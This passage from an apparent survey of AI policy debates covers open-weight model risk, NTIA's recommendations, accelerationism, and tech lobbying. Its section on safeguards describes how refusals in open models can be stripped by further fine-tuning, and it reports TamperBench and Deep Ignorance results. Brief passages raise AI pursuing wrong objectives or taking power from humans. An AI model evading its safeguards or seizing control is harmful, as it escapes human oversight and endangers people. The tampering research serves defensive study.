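2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had free tools for this, among them "fuzzers", which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.
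3. Describe the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own software, protect their systems in layers and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model. Nor were closed models clearly safer, since a company cannot easily tell a criminal's search from a security team's.
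5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Language models were already improving the defenders' tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. In this case, defenders would keep getting the best tools and investing in them, and better models would not tip the balance sharply towards attackers.

The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low. When they applied the same steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found that the marginal risk was high. Users had adapted open image models to depict particular people. The software ran on an ordinary laptop or phone and nobody could withdraw it, so the researchers recommended action against the websites and apps that spread the images.

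The researchers also used the framework to grade seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Most had described a threat without showing that open models made it worse. The studies were not necessarily wrong, but in early 2024 they did not prove the case for restricting open models.

In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview showed that the conclusion about software flaws was out of date. Anthropic restricted the model, which gave its partners time to fix flaws first, but that head start lasts only until an open model has the same abilities. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best open models trail closed ones by only several months. The framework still works because anyone can repeat its six steps with new evidence, but a finding of low marginal risk applies only to the models that researchers examined.

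Kapoor and colleagues also noted that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits, cannot cover unforeseen dangers, and leaves out AI takeover. The choice of baseline also matters. If each new open model is compared only with the last one, small increases in danger can add up to a large one that no single comparison reveals.

### The Commerce Department's report

In a 2023 executive order, Biden told the Commerce Department to study open weights. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, led a joint letter urging "great caution" about regulating their publication (Mozilla, 2024). The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, received 332 public comments and considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor them, or simply promote them.

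NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) recommended monitoring open models. The agency adopted the idea of marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out ever needing them. It advised the government to collect evidence, with audits if necessary, measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and set indicators that would signal a need to act, possibly by restricting access.

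Open-source developers got most of what they wanted from an administration that took catastrophic risk seriously. It is less clear whether their comments decided the matter, though NTIA wrote that it had based its report largely on the responses it received. The agency acknowledged that its advice had a weak point, because the evidence for restricting a model might appear only after someone had released a model with the dangerous ability, too late to restrict that one.

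### The replies

That timing problem is the core of the case against free release, because a company can publish its weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. Few people on either side think this matters much for models well behind the frontier. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that for the most capable models the risk might soon outweigh the benefits, and that developers could pursue many of the same goals in other ways, such as giving vetted researchers access.

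Defenders of open models answer that delay causes harm too, because people who would have used the model go without it. Howard also argues that a licensing regime would be hard to reverse, because the companies it enriches would fight to keep it. Both sides warn against a step that is hard to reverse, but they disagree about which step that is. Giving vetted researchers access does not fully satisfy defenders of open models either, because the company still decides who qualifies.

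The other main reply is that safeguards on open models are easy to remove. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests only after pre-training, and this later training leaves most of what the model knows in place. Anyone with the weights can remove most of the refusals by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies. They can even damage the safeguards by accident while training the model for a harmless task. People can also trick closed models into answering, but the company can notice, fix the weakness and ban the user.

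### Experiments on safeguards that last

Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive such tampering, and Hossain and colleagues tested how well these attempts work. They tested 21 open-weight models, most of them small, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. They subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering and tried many settings of each kind to find the most damaging. To exclude models that the tampering had broken, they counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They then rated the answers to harmful requests from 0, a refusal, to 1, a full and convincing reply.

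Every model's worst harm score was above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. One hardening method lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from 0.45 to about 0.18. The team also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. Against a deliberately weak attack, one well-tuned defence cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave results similar to those for the small ones.

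These defences try to stop a model from using what it has learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, tried to keep the knowledge out. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to find suspect documents, about 8 per cent of the total. In one version they removed all of these, and in another they used a second program to restore some of the harmless ones late in training. The full two-stage filter would take less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

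The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and no better than chance on one of the two tests of knowledge related to biological threats. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on some 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps, but the filtering remained effective. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, often within a few dozen.

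The method has limits. The filtered models could use a relevant passage when the researchers put it into the prompt, and no combination of defences held when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text. The questions tested harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one, and the models were far smaller than frontier models. A much more capable model might work out some of what the filter had removed. The researchers also note that the model adds little to the danger if an attacker can find the missing information by searching.

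Even so, the experiment weakens both camps' claim that nothing a developer does before release can matter afterwards. It suggests that open developers could meet a duty to filter their training data and test whether the effects survive tampering. Filtering suits dangers that depend on specialized knowledge, but it would be much harder to apply to hacking, where the dangerous skill is close to ordinary programming.

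### China's lead

American and French companies led the defence of open models in 2023, but by 2026 Chinese companies published the most widely used ones. According to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, the largest share of any country. Zhang reports that people downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, against 418 million downloads for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Both articles come from Chinese state media, but the figures are from Hugging Face, an American company. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly. But Long Yue (2026), of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, also found that the six most popular models on OpenRouter,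 a service through which developers reach many companies' models, were all Chinese.

American companies still release some models openly, but they have become more selective. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open-source AI the way forward, but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. OpenAI moved toward openness that August by releasing its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, while keeping its strongest models closed.

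The Chinese lead gives open-source developers a new argument. If a Chinese model of the same ability is already available to everyone, an American one adds little danger, and a law against it would mainly drive users to the Chinese one. This argument holds only up to the level of ability that Chinese companies have already published, so it doesn't apply to an American model that would be the first with a dangerous ability. It does show how little one country's law can achieve alone. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at particular chokepoints.

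The Trump administration has favoured American open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that its plan for voluntary government review of advanced models before release leaves out open ones. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption applies to models made by American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the rules. If open models lag far enough behind closed ones, reviewing them would add cost and do little for safety. Otherwise the exemption is hard to defend, because a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall an open one.

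Companies that use open models have also begun to lobby for them. On 2 December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). One benefit it named was lower costs for businesses, which Howard's essay had hardly mentioned.

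## Free-market institutes and accelerationists: the case against precaution

Open-source developers mostly object to particular duties they cannot meet, while thinkers at free-market institutes object to the principle behind those duties, that people should show a technology is reasonably safe before releasing it. They argue that people do better when free to experiment, and had made that case about the internet, drones and driverless cars for years before anyone proposed a law on frontier models. Since 2022 the effective accelerationists, a younger and much louder group, have opposed the same laws, arguing that the universe tends towards more intelligence and that people should help it along.

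### Permissionless innovation

The best-known advocate of the institutes' position is Adam Thierer, who spent 12 years at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and now works at the R Street Institute in Washington. In his 2014 book, *Permissionless Innovation*, he argued against letting fear of "hypothetical worst-case scenarios" drive every policy decision. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, cites his argument to support the view that the instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the case for doing so. Christopher Koopman, who wrote with Thierer at Mercatus, later helped found the Abundance Institute, which applies the same doctrine to AI and energy.

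The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Legislators have to choose a default. As Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, puts it, precaution treats a new algorithm as guilty until proven innocent, and permissionless innovation treats it as innocent until proven guilty.
2. Nobody can foresee most uses of a general technology, good or bad. Thousands of people trying things out will learn more than a regulator who decides beforehand.
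3. A rule that prevents harm also prevents some benefits, and people notice only the harm. A faulty product makes the news, but a medicine that nobody developed does not.
4. Most of the harm people could do with AI is already illegal. Laws on fraud, negligence, defective products and discrimination apply whatever tool the offender used, and legislators can fill a gap once they know what it looks like.
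5. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants a restriction. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted law against specific abuses.

The main evidence against precaution is the history of the internet. In the 1990s Congress shielded websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, and the Clinton administration left online commerce largely to private companies. Europe regulated more, and the companies that came to dominate the internet were nearly all American. This is suggestive, but the two economies differ in many other ways. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, a 2024 article by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, attributes Europe's lag mainly to a fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy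 laws and a failure to attract foreign talent.

The argument also has more force against some AI laws than others. Thierer opposes what he calls "mother, may I" regulation, as R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* records. The phrase fits the licences that Altman proposed in 2023, but it fits SB 53 poorly, since a Californian developer needs nobody's permission to release a model. Free-market institutes have split on laws like SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute accepts mandated transparency, while *The high price of regulating AI* objects to the states' "broad compliance duties", which can slow a small company even when nobody has to approve its product.

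### Harm that courts cannot repair

Lawsuits deter carelessness too little when the party at fault can't pay for the damage. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but a court can collect at most $5 billion, so the company's expected bill is only $50 million. The threat of lawsuits therefore justifies only a twentieth as much safety spending as the danger does. The gap is smaller for the leading AI developers, which are worth far more than $5 billion, and compulsory insurance could narrow it for the rest. Neither helps much when the harm is so large that no company could pay for it. Learning by trial and error has a similar limit, because it works only if people survive the errors.

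Thierer makes an exception for concrete, near-term threats, so he and the supporters of AI safety laws both accept that some dangers justify acting in advance. They disagree about how much evidence a legislator needs first. If legislators wait for a concrete threat, the evidence may come too late, a weakness that NTIA admitted in its advice on open models. Free-market writers reply that a looser test has no natural limit, since somebody can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology.

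They also reply that caution kills people too, only less visibly. Nuclear power is their favourite example. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) calls the failure to build it on a large scale perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, and blames the precautionary principle, which he says opponents of nuclear power invented. He is probably wrong about its origin, since historians usually trace the principle to West German air pollution law in the early 1970s. The example is still strong. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through dirty air, and nuclear power about 0.03, including Chernobyl and Fukushima.

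How far this applies to AI depends largely on whether caution would be temporary. Delaying a model by six months postpones its benefits by six months, which could mean many lives lost if AI speeds up medicine as much as optimists hope. A severe enough catastrophe could prevent those benefits altogether, so the comparison favours a short delay. But American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, though nobody had set out to impose a pause that long. Supporters of AI laws can guard against this with rules that expire or that agencies must review, as SB 53 partly provides for its definitions. It would be harder to keep a licensing agency temporary, because the agency would have little reason to close itself down.

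Some critics think the free-market side has framed the choice unfairly. In a white paper discussed in Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir accuse policymakers in the United States and Britain of presenting precaution as Luddism, meaning hostility to machines. The complaint has some merit, since hardly any law imposes the pure form of precaution that Thierer describes, and most combine rules made in advance with remedies afterwards.

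### Effective accelerationism and its physics

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The term plays on effective altruism, many of whose followers fear advanced AI. The account described the idea as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and several users asked what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified the person behind the account as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips.

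Verdon and others set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022). They start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's theory that when energy keeps flowing through matter, as sunlight does through the Earth's surface, the matter can rearrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse more of that energy. Living things do this well, and reproduction makes more of them. Intelligence helps organisms find resources. Companies and states also look for resources, and competition moves capital towards those that use it best, so Verdon and his co-writers regard capitalism as a form of intelligence. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy, and that people should follow "the will of the universe" by helping civilization grow. They argue that regulators hinder this growth by reducing variety and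 by trying to steer an economy that is too chaotic for anyone to steer.

The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

P(forward) is the probability that a process happens, P(reverse) the probability that it runs backwards, ΔS the entropy (roughly, disorder) that the process creates, and k a constant of nature. The formula explains why eggs break and never reassemble. But it compares a process with its own reversal, while the e/acc argument depends on comparing two different futures, which also requires knowing how quickly each can come about. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at room temperature, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. Creating entropy also doesn't require intelligence. A forest fire disperses a forest's stored energy much faster than the living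 forest does.

The *Notes* also rely on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher:

dw̄/dt = Var(w)

Here w is fitness, or success at reproducing, w̄ is its average in a population, and Var(w) measures how much inherited fitness varies between individuals. The greater this variation, the faster natural selection raises the average. Verdon and his co-writers take this as a reason to let companies and countries try as many things as possible. But the average rises because the unsuccessful die out while the others survive. Variety is useful as long as one failure doesn't destroy the rest, which isn't true of an experiment that could kill everyone.

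Even a perfect physical theory would not show what people should want because, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century, no description of how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be. A reader commenting on the *Notes* illustrated this with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe evidently wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The appeal to physics also undermines the case for accelerationism. If physics guarantees growth, then growth does not depend on accelerationists, and if regulators can prevent growth, physics does not guarantee it.

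Defenders of the argument could repair it by adding the premise that more intelligence is good in itself, whether it belongs to people or machines. Verdon seems to believe this. The *Notes* disclaim any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some of the movement, Verdon included, call themselves post-humanists. On that view, machines replacing humanity might not be a catastrophe, but few other opponents of AI regulation would agree. Defenders could instead drop the cosmic purpose and argue that a society that stops growing will lose to societies that don't. That is a serious argument, but it does not depend on thermodynamics or rule out testing a model before release.

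### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz later became a leading lobbyist on AI, brought accelerationism to a much larger audience, without its post-humanism. He told a podcast that he wrote the first of his 2023 essays because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). He was also writing about his own investments; according to TIME, his fund backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023.

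In his June essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no more goals than a toaster. Few safety researchers make the claim he rejects. A chess program is not alive, but it pursues checkmate and counters its opponent's attempts to prevent it. Researchers worry about a much more capable program pursuing the wrong objective. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published an annotated copy of the essay, notes that Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor a few pages before insisting that AI is only code.

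Andreessen's better objection is that the fear of extinction is unscientific, because nobody has said what evidence would disprove it or how to tell when the danger is near. Supporters of safety laws have only a partial answer. They can test for particular abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, but nobody knows which results would signal a risk of extinction. His own forecast that AI will save the world fails the same standard, because nobody could test it in 2023 either. He agrees with Thierer on misuse. Hacking a government computer or making a biological weapon is already a crime, so he thinks the authorities should enforce existing laws and use AI to help.

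*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on 16 October 2023. Andreessen argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, since populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. Citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus, he says inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, so slowing them down mostly hurts other people. He describes a campaign against technology that goes by names including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", and states that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", which he calls a form of murder. He lists Beff Jezos first among his patron saints, but while the *Notes* describe following the universe, Andreessen insists that the "techno-capital machine" works for people.

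Nordhaus's figure is a good reason to think that markets produce too little innovation, but it covers only benefits. A company that keeps 2 per cent of the good it does may also pay for only a small part of the harm. Whether it releases models too slowly or too quickly depends on whether the benefit or the harm to others is larger, and the manifesto does not discuss how large the harm might be. The charge of murder is also too broad, because it would apply equally to anyone who ran a safety trial on a new drug. Andreessen called his philosophy material rather than political and denied being a utopian. Meyer (2023) disputed both claims in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

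### A reply from another optimist

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered the manifesto six weeks later. He shared much of its enthusiasm for technology, and thought that delays to drugs and vaccines had caused a great many deaths. But he wanted people to choose which technologies to speed up, and he called his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralized and democratic.

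Thierer and Andreessen mostly ask how fast technology should advance, while Buterin asks whether a given technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a new virus in 2042. Prediction markets indicate that it may spread, pocket devices can detect it in a breath, filters keep indoor air clean, and within weeks any modern hospital should be able to make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak dies out without compulsory vaccination or a lockdown. He objects to e/acc because if everyone accelerates everything where attack is easier than defence, the result is either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection from one. He adds that a decentralized version of e/acc still has no good answer if AI takes power from humans as a whole.

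He was most troubled by AI safety researchers' objection that building all this defence might take decades, while dangerous AI might be only a few years away. He replied with two measures that most accelerationists would dislike. One is legal liability, placed first on people who use AI, since they decide what it does. Because he accepted that some users could never pay for a catastrophe, he would also consider liability for the companies that build or run the models, and even for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give everybody a reason to secure their systems.

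If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured party. Consumer hardware would be unaffected. The proposal is surprising because he thinks delaying technology normally does great harm, and it would need the cooperation of the governments whose armed forces he considers the most likely source of disaster.

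### Into the White House

These ideas reached the American government mainly through people who already held them. The 2020 White House guidance on AI had made a mild form of Thierer's argument official policy, and he made the case to Congress again in June 2024, in a *Submitted Statement* (2024) to its Joint Economic Committee. After the 2024 election, Trump made the venture capitalist David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sacks later accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a White House adviser on AI. Sacks's extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency gave him a conflict of interest, and Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses him of steering policy to benefit those industries.

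Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest public statement of the new policy at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told world leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). He also suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, as Andreessen had argued in June 2023. But he said that safety concerns would not be abandoned, and he promised that AI would benefit workers.

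The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed Vance's speech as a "permissionless innovation-oriented vision" and a rejection of precaution. This shows that the main advocates of permissionless innovation recognized their doctrine in the speech, but not that Vance got it from them.

The link is firmer for the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Its main staff drafter, Dean Ball, had come from Mercatus. Many of the plan's more than 90 recommendations closely follow Thierer's premises. They direct agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back, set up places where companies can test products under lighter rules, and consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money. They also encourage open-weight models. Trump went further against state laws in an executive order that December.

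Other parts of the plan are precautionary. It calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, and for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. These measures are close to Howard's idea of guarding the physical bottlenecks, and they can fit within Thierer's exception for concrete threats. Neither the speech nor the plan visibly draws on the thermodynamic argument.

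### A movement or a style

By the usual tests e/acc was barely a movement, since it had no membership, officers or legislative programme. It existed mostly in posts, newsletters and live audio discussions on Twitter. Followers added "e/acc" to their account names, as did Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls e/acc and effective altruism alike a thin philosophical veneer over the technology industry's old impulses. That seems unfair to Verdon, who is clearly sincere about the physics, but it describes many people who took up the label without reading the *Notes*.

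The institutes, by contrast, have salaried staff who testify, draft model laws and move in and out of government, but few people outside Washington have heard of them. The accelerationists gave the wider cause its slogans and its word for opponents, "doomers". By September 2026 that word had reached the president's plans, according to Curi's *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (2026).

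### Where they stand in 2026

Andreessen has not softened his position. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued a podcast about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. In April it published *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate between Verdon, who still runs Extropic, and Buterin about whether anyone can steer AI progress. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes Verdon's side as pushing progress forward as quickly as possible and Buterin's as accelerating more carefully, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Thierer remains at R Street, where he now also opposes the growing number of state AI laws.

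Sacks was no longer AI czar by June, when *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his estimate that America was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose its lead by overregulating. In September, while still advising Trump, he told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety should be left to the companies (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

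The same month, Trump called the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax, and promised an "AI Force" and no slowdown (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown*). Officials and executives competed to lead it. On 4 October, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reported that the president had chosen his director of national intelligence, who had been the country's chief securities regulator for most of Trump's first term.

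## Technology companies, investors and their trade associations

The institutes and accelerationists supplied arguments, and a few of their allies became officials. The companies that AI safety laws would regulate, and their investors, have much more money and staff, but they do not all want the same thing. Some developers have endorsed a state law, while the loudest business opponents since 2024 have been venture capital firms, which do not build frontier models.

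### How companies lobby

The simplest method is direct lobbying, in which a company's employees or hired firms meet legislators and officials. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 federal lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

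Companies also work through trade associations, which let members share the cost of lobbying and oppose a popular bill without doing so by name. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, which appears to concern the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025, has 41 entries. Google and Meta are on the list. Amazon is not, but TechNet is, and an Amazon executive sits on TechNet's executive council. The list also includes the Meat Institute and the National Apartment Association, probably because businesses that merely use AI would have to follow state laws too.

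Companies also fund research. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 per cent. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group critical of corporate power, notes that the centre belongs to ITIF, a think tank with funding from Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. ITIF told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without the money. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the European Commission's own cost study, objected to the estimate itself because it applied to all AI the costs that the draft law imposed only on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring.

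Other campaigns are meant to show public support. In September 2024 Meta organized "EU needs AI", an open letter on behalf of European businesses. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) found that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received its money or had a close partnership with it. Many others had no known tie to the company. During the debate on an earlier EU technology law, a Google-funded group called the Connected Commerce Council sent members of the European Parliament voting advice in the names of small businesses. Most of the businesses that journalists contacted did not remember signing.

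### The main associations

- Chamber of Progress, in Washington, describes itself as a centre-left coalition. Its corporate partners have included Amazon and Google.
- TechNet lobbies in Congress and in state capitals. TechNet lists executives from Google, Amazon, Nasdaq and the venture firm Kleiner Perkins on its executive council.
- NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, is best known for suing states over their social media laws.
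- The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, among others, in Washington and Brussels.
- DigitalEurope, the association that resisted "red lines" in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, is among the ten biggest spenders on technology lobbying in Brussels, according to The Brussels Times.
- The American Edge Project is an advocacy group rather than a trade association. Facebook, now Meta, helped to launch it in 2020 and provided most of its early money. Its advertising argues that regulating American technology companies helps China.

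A company that belongs to a trade association may not agree with all of its positions. Chamber of Progress' corporate partners have neither a vote nor a veto, according to a standing note in its *Tech agrees to internal and external testing prior to releasing AI systems*. A company that strongly objects can leave, so years of membership suggest that it accepts the association's general direction, but they are weak evidence of its view on any one bill.

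### What they spend

For the Washington figures below, Issue One and another watchdog, in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), added up companies' own disclosures. LobbyControl, a German nonprofit, and its partner Corporate Europe Observatory compile the Brussels figures from the EU's voluntary lobby register. Both groups campaign for tighter limits on lobbying. Their wider count appears in Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, and in a TechCentral.ie article (2025).

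| Place and period | Total | Who is in it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, January to June 2026 | $41.8 million | 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their leading associations | Issue One |
| Washington, July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | POGO |
| Brussels, per year, as of May 2026 | €73 million | The 23 technology companies and associations declaring €1 million or more | LobbyControl |
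| Brussels, per year, as of October 2025 | €151 million | All 733 registered digital companies and associations | TechCentral.ie |

These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including child safety, privacy, taxes and competition law, so none of them measures lobbying on AI safety specifically. The Washington totals also leave out lobbying in state capitals, advertising, gifts to think tanks and election spending. Meta is the biggest spender in both Washington and Brussels. It spent $5.9 million in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and it spends at least €10 million a year in Brussels.

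Estimates of lobbying spending are also imprecise. Issue One's second-quarter figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia add up to $4.4 million, while POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the same companies and quarter. In Brussels, companies declare their spending as a range, and LobbyControl uses the lowest figure. After LobbyControl and another group complained about errors in 2025, officials and companies changed or removed entries worth €47.7 million, most of which were too high. The increase in spending is clearer than the exact totals, since the 23 biggest technology spenders in Brussels declare 58 per cent more than in 2020.

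SOMO reports that in the first half of 2025 the largest technology companies met senior European Commission staff more than once per working day on average, and that they discussed AI more than anything else. A *Financial Times* analysis found that Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with EU officials than any European company (Kitson, 2026, *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*). These findings show that the companies had access to officials, but not whether officials did what they asked.

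### "Little Tech"

In December 2023 Ben Horowitz announced that Andreessen Horowitz, the firm he founded with Marc Andreessen, would support political candidates who were optimistic about technology. In July 2024 the two founders published *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz 2024), which named the firm's cause "Little Tech", meaning start-ups rather than the established giants, and called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to it. They promised to stay out of any political fight that did not concern start-ups.

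California's SB 1047 became the first large test of the industry's opposition. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter that voters could send to their representatives. Y Combinator organized a letter from start-ups warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called that claim "categorically false". Both investors presented the bill as a way for the biggest AI companies to keep out newcomers, but *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, published in Transformer, a newsletter sympathetic to AI safety laws, found that no large technology company publicly supported it. The article also pointed out that the bill's strictest duties applied to models costing more than $100 million to train, and that both investors owned stakes in OpenAI.

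Media scholar Dave Karpf noted in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024) that most of the nearly $50 million Andreessen Horowitz had put into political committees went to one that backed the cryptocurrency industry, in which the firm invests heavily. Still, start-ups do have an interest in laws that do not name them, because many build on open-weight models from larger companies and would lose out if a law made those companies stop publishing the models.

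In 2025 the campaign moved to New York, where Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a "lobbying blitz" against the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Much of it ran through the American Innovators Network, whose partners also included Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49 per cent stake that June. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against New York bills. Its Google advertisements about the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times. These sums are far smaller than Meta's federal lobbying budget, but money goes much further in a single state.

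Several things probably explain why investors have been more vocal than the largest developers. The big companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models, which made it awkward to oppose a law requiring tests. They also depend on governments for contracts and permits and face lawsuits over competition and child safety, whereas an investment firm has no consumer brand to protect. The big companies could let trade associations object for them, and a small company attracts more sympathy than Google. Andreessen had also made his views public before any of these bills existed. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, said that some leading AI companies gave detailed comments on his drafts, while Californian venture capital groups chose not to and then spent money to defeat the bill.

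### Fifty sets of rules

The first of the industry's two main arguments is against separate state laws. A company offers an AI model online to the whole country at once and cannot easily make a different version for each state, so it has to follow every state's definitions, deadlines and reporting forms. Google can hire lawyers to do this, but a start-up with ten employees may have to stay out of some markets or give up. American Innovators Network's *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* describes the patchwork of state laws as "a complete barrier to entry for startups". State laws also raise a democratic objection, because when companies follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, California's legislature in effect makes rules for people in Ohio, who cannot vote it out.

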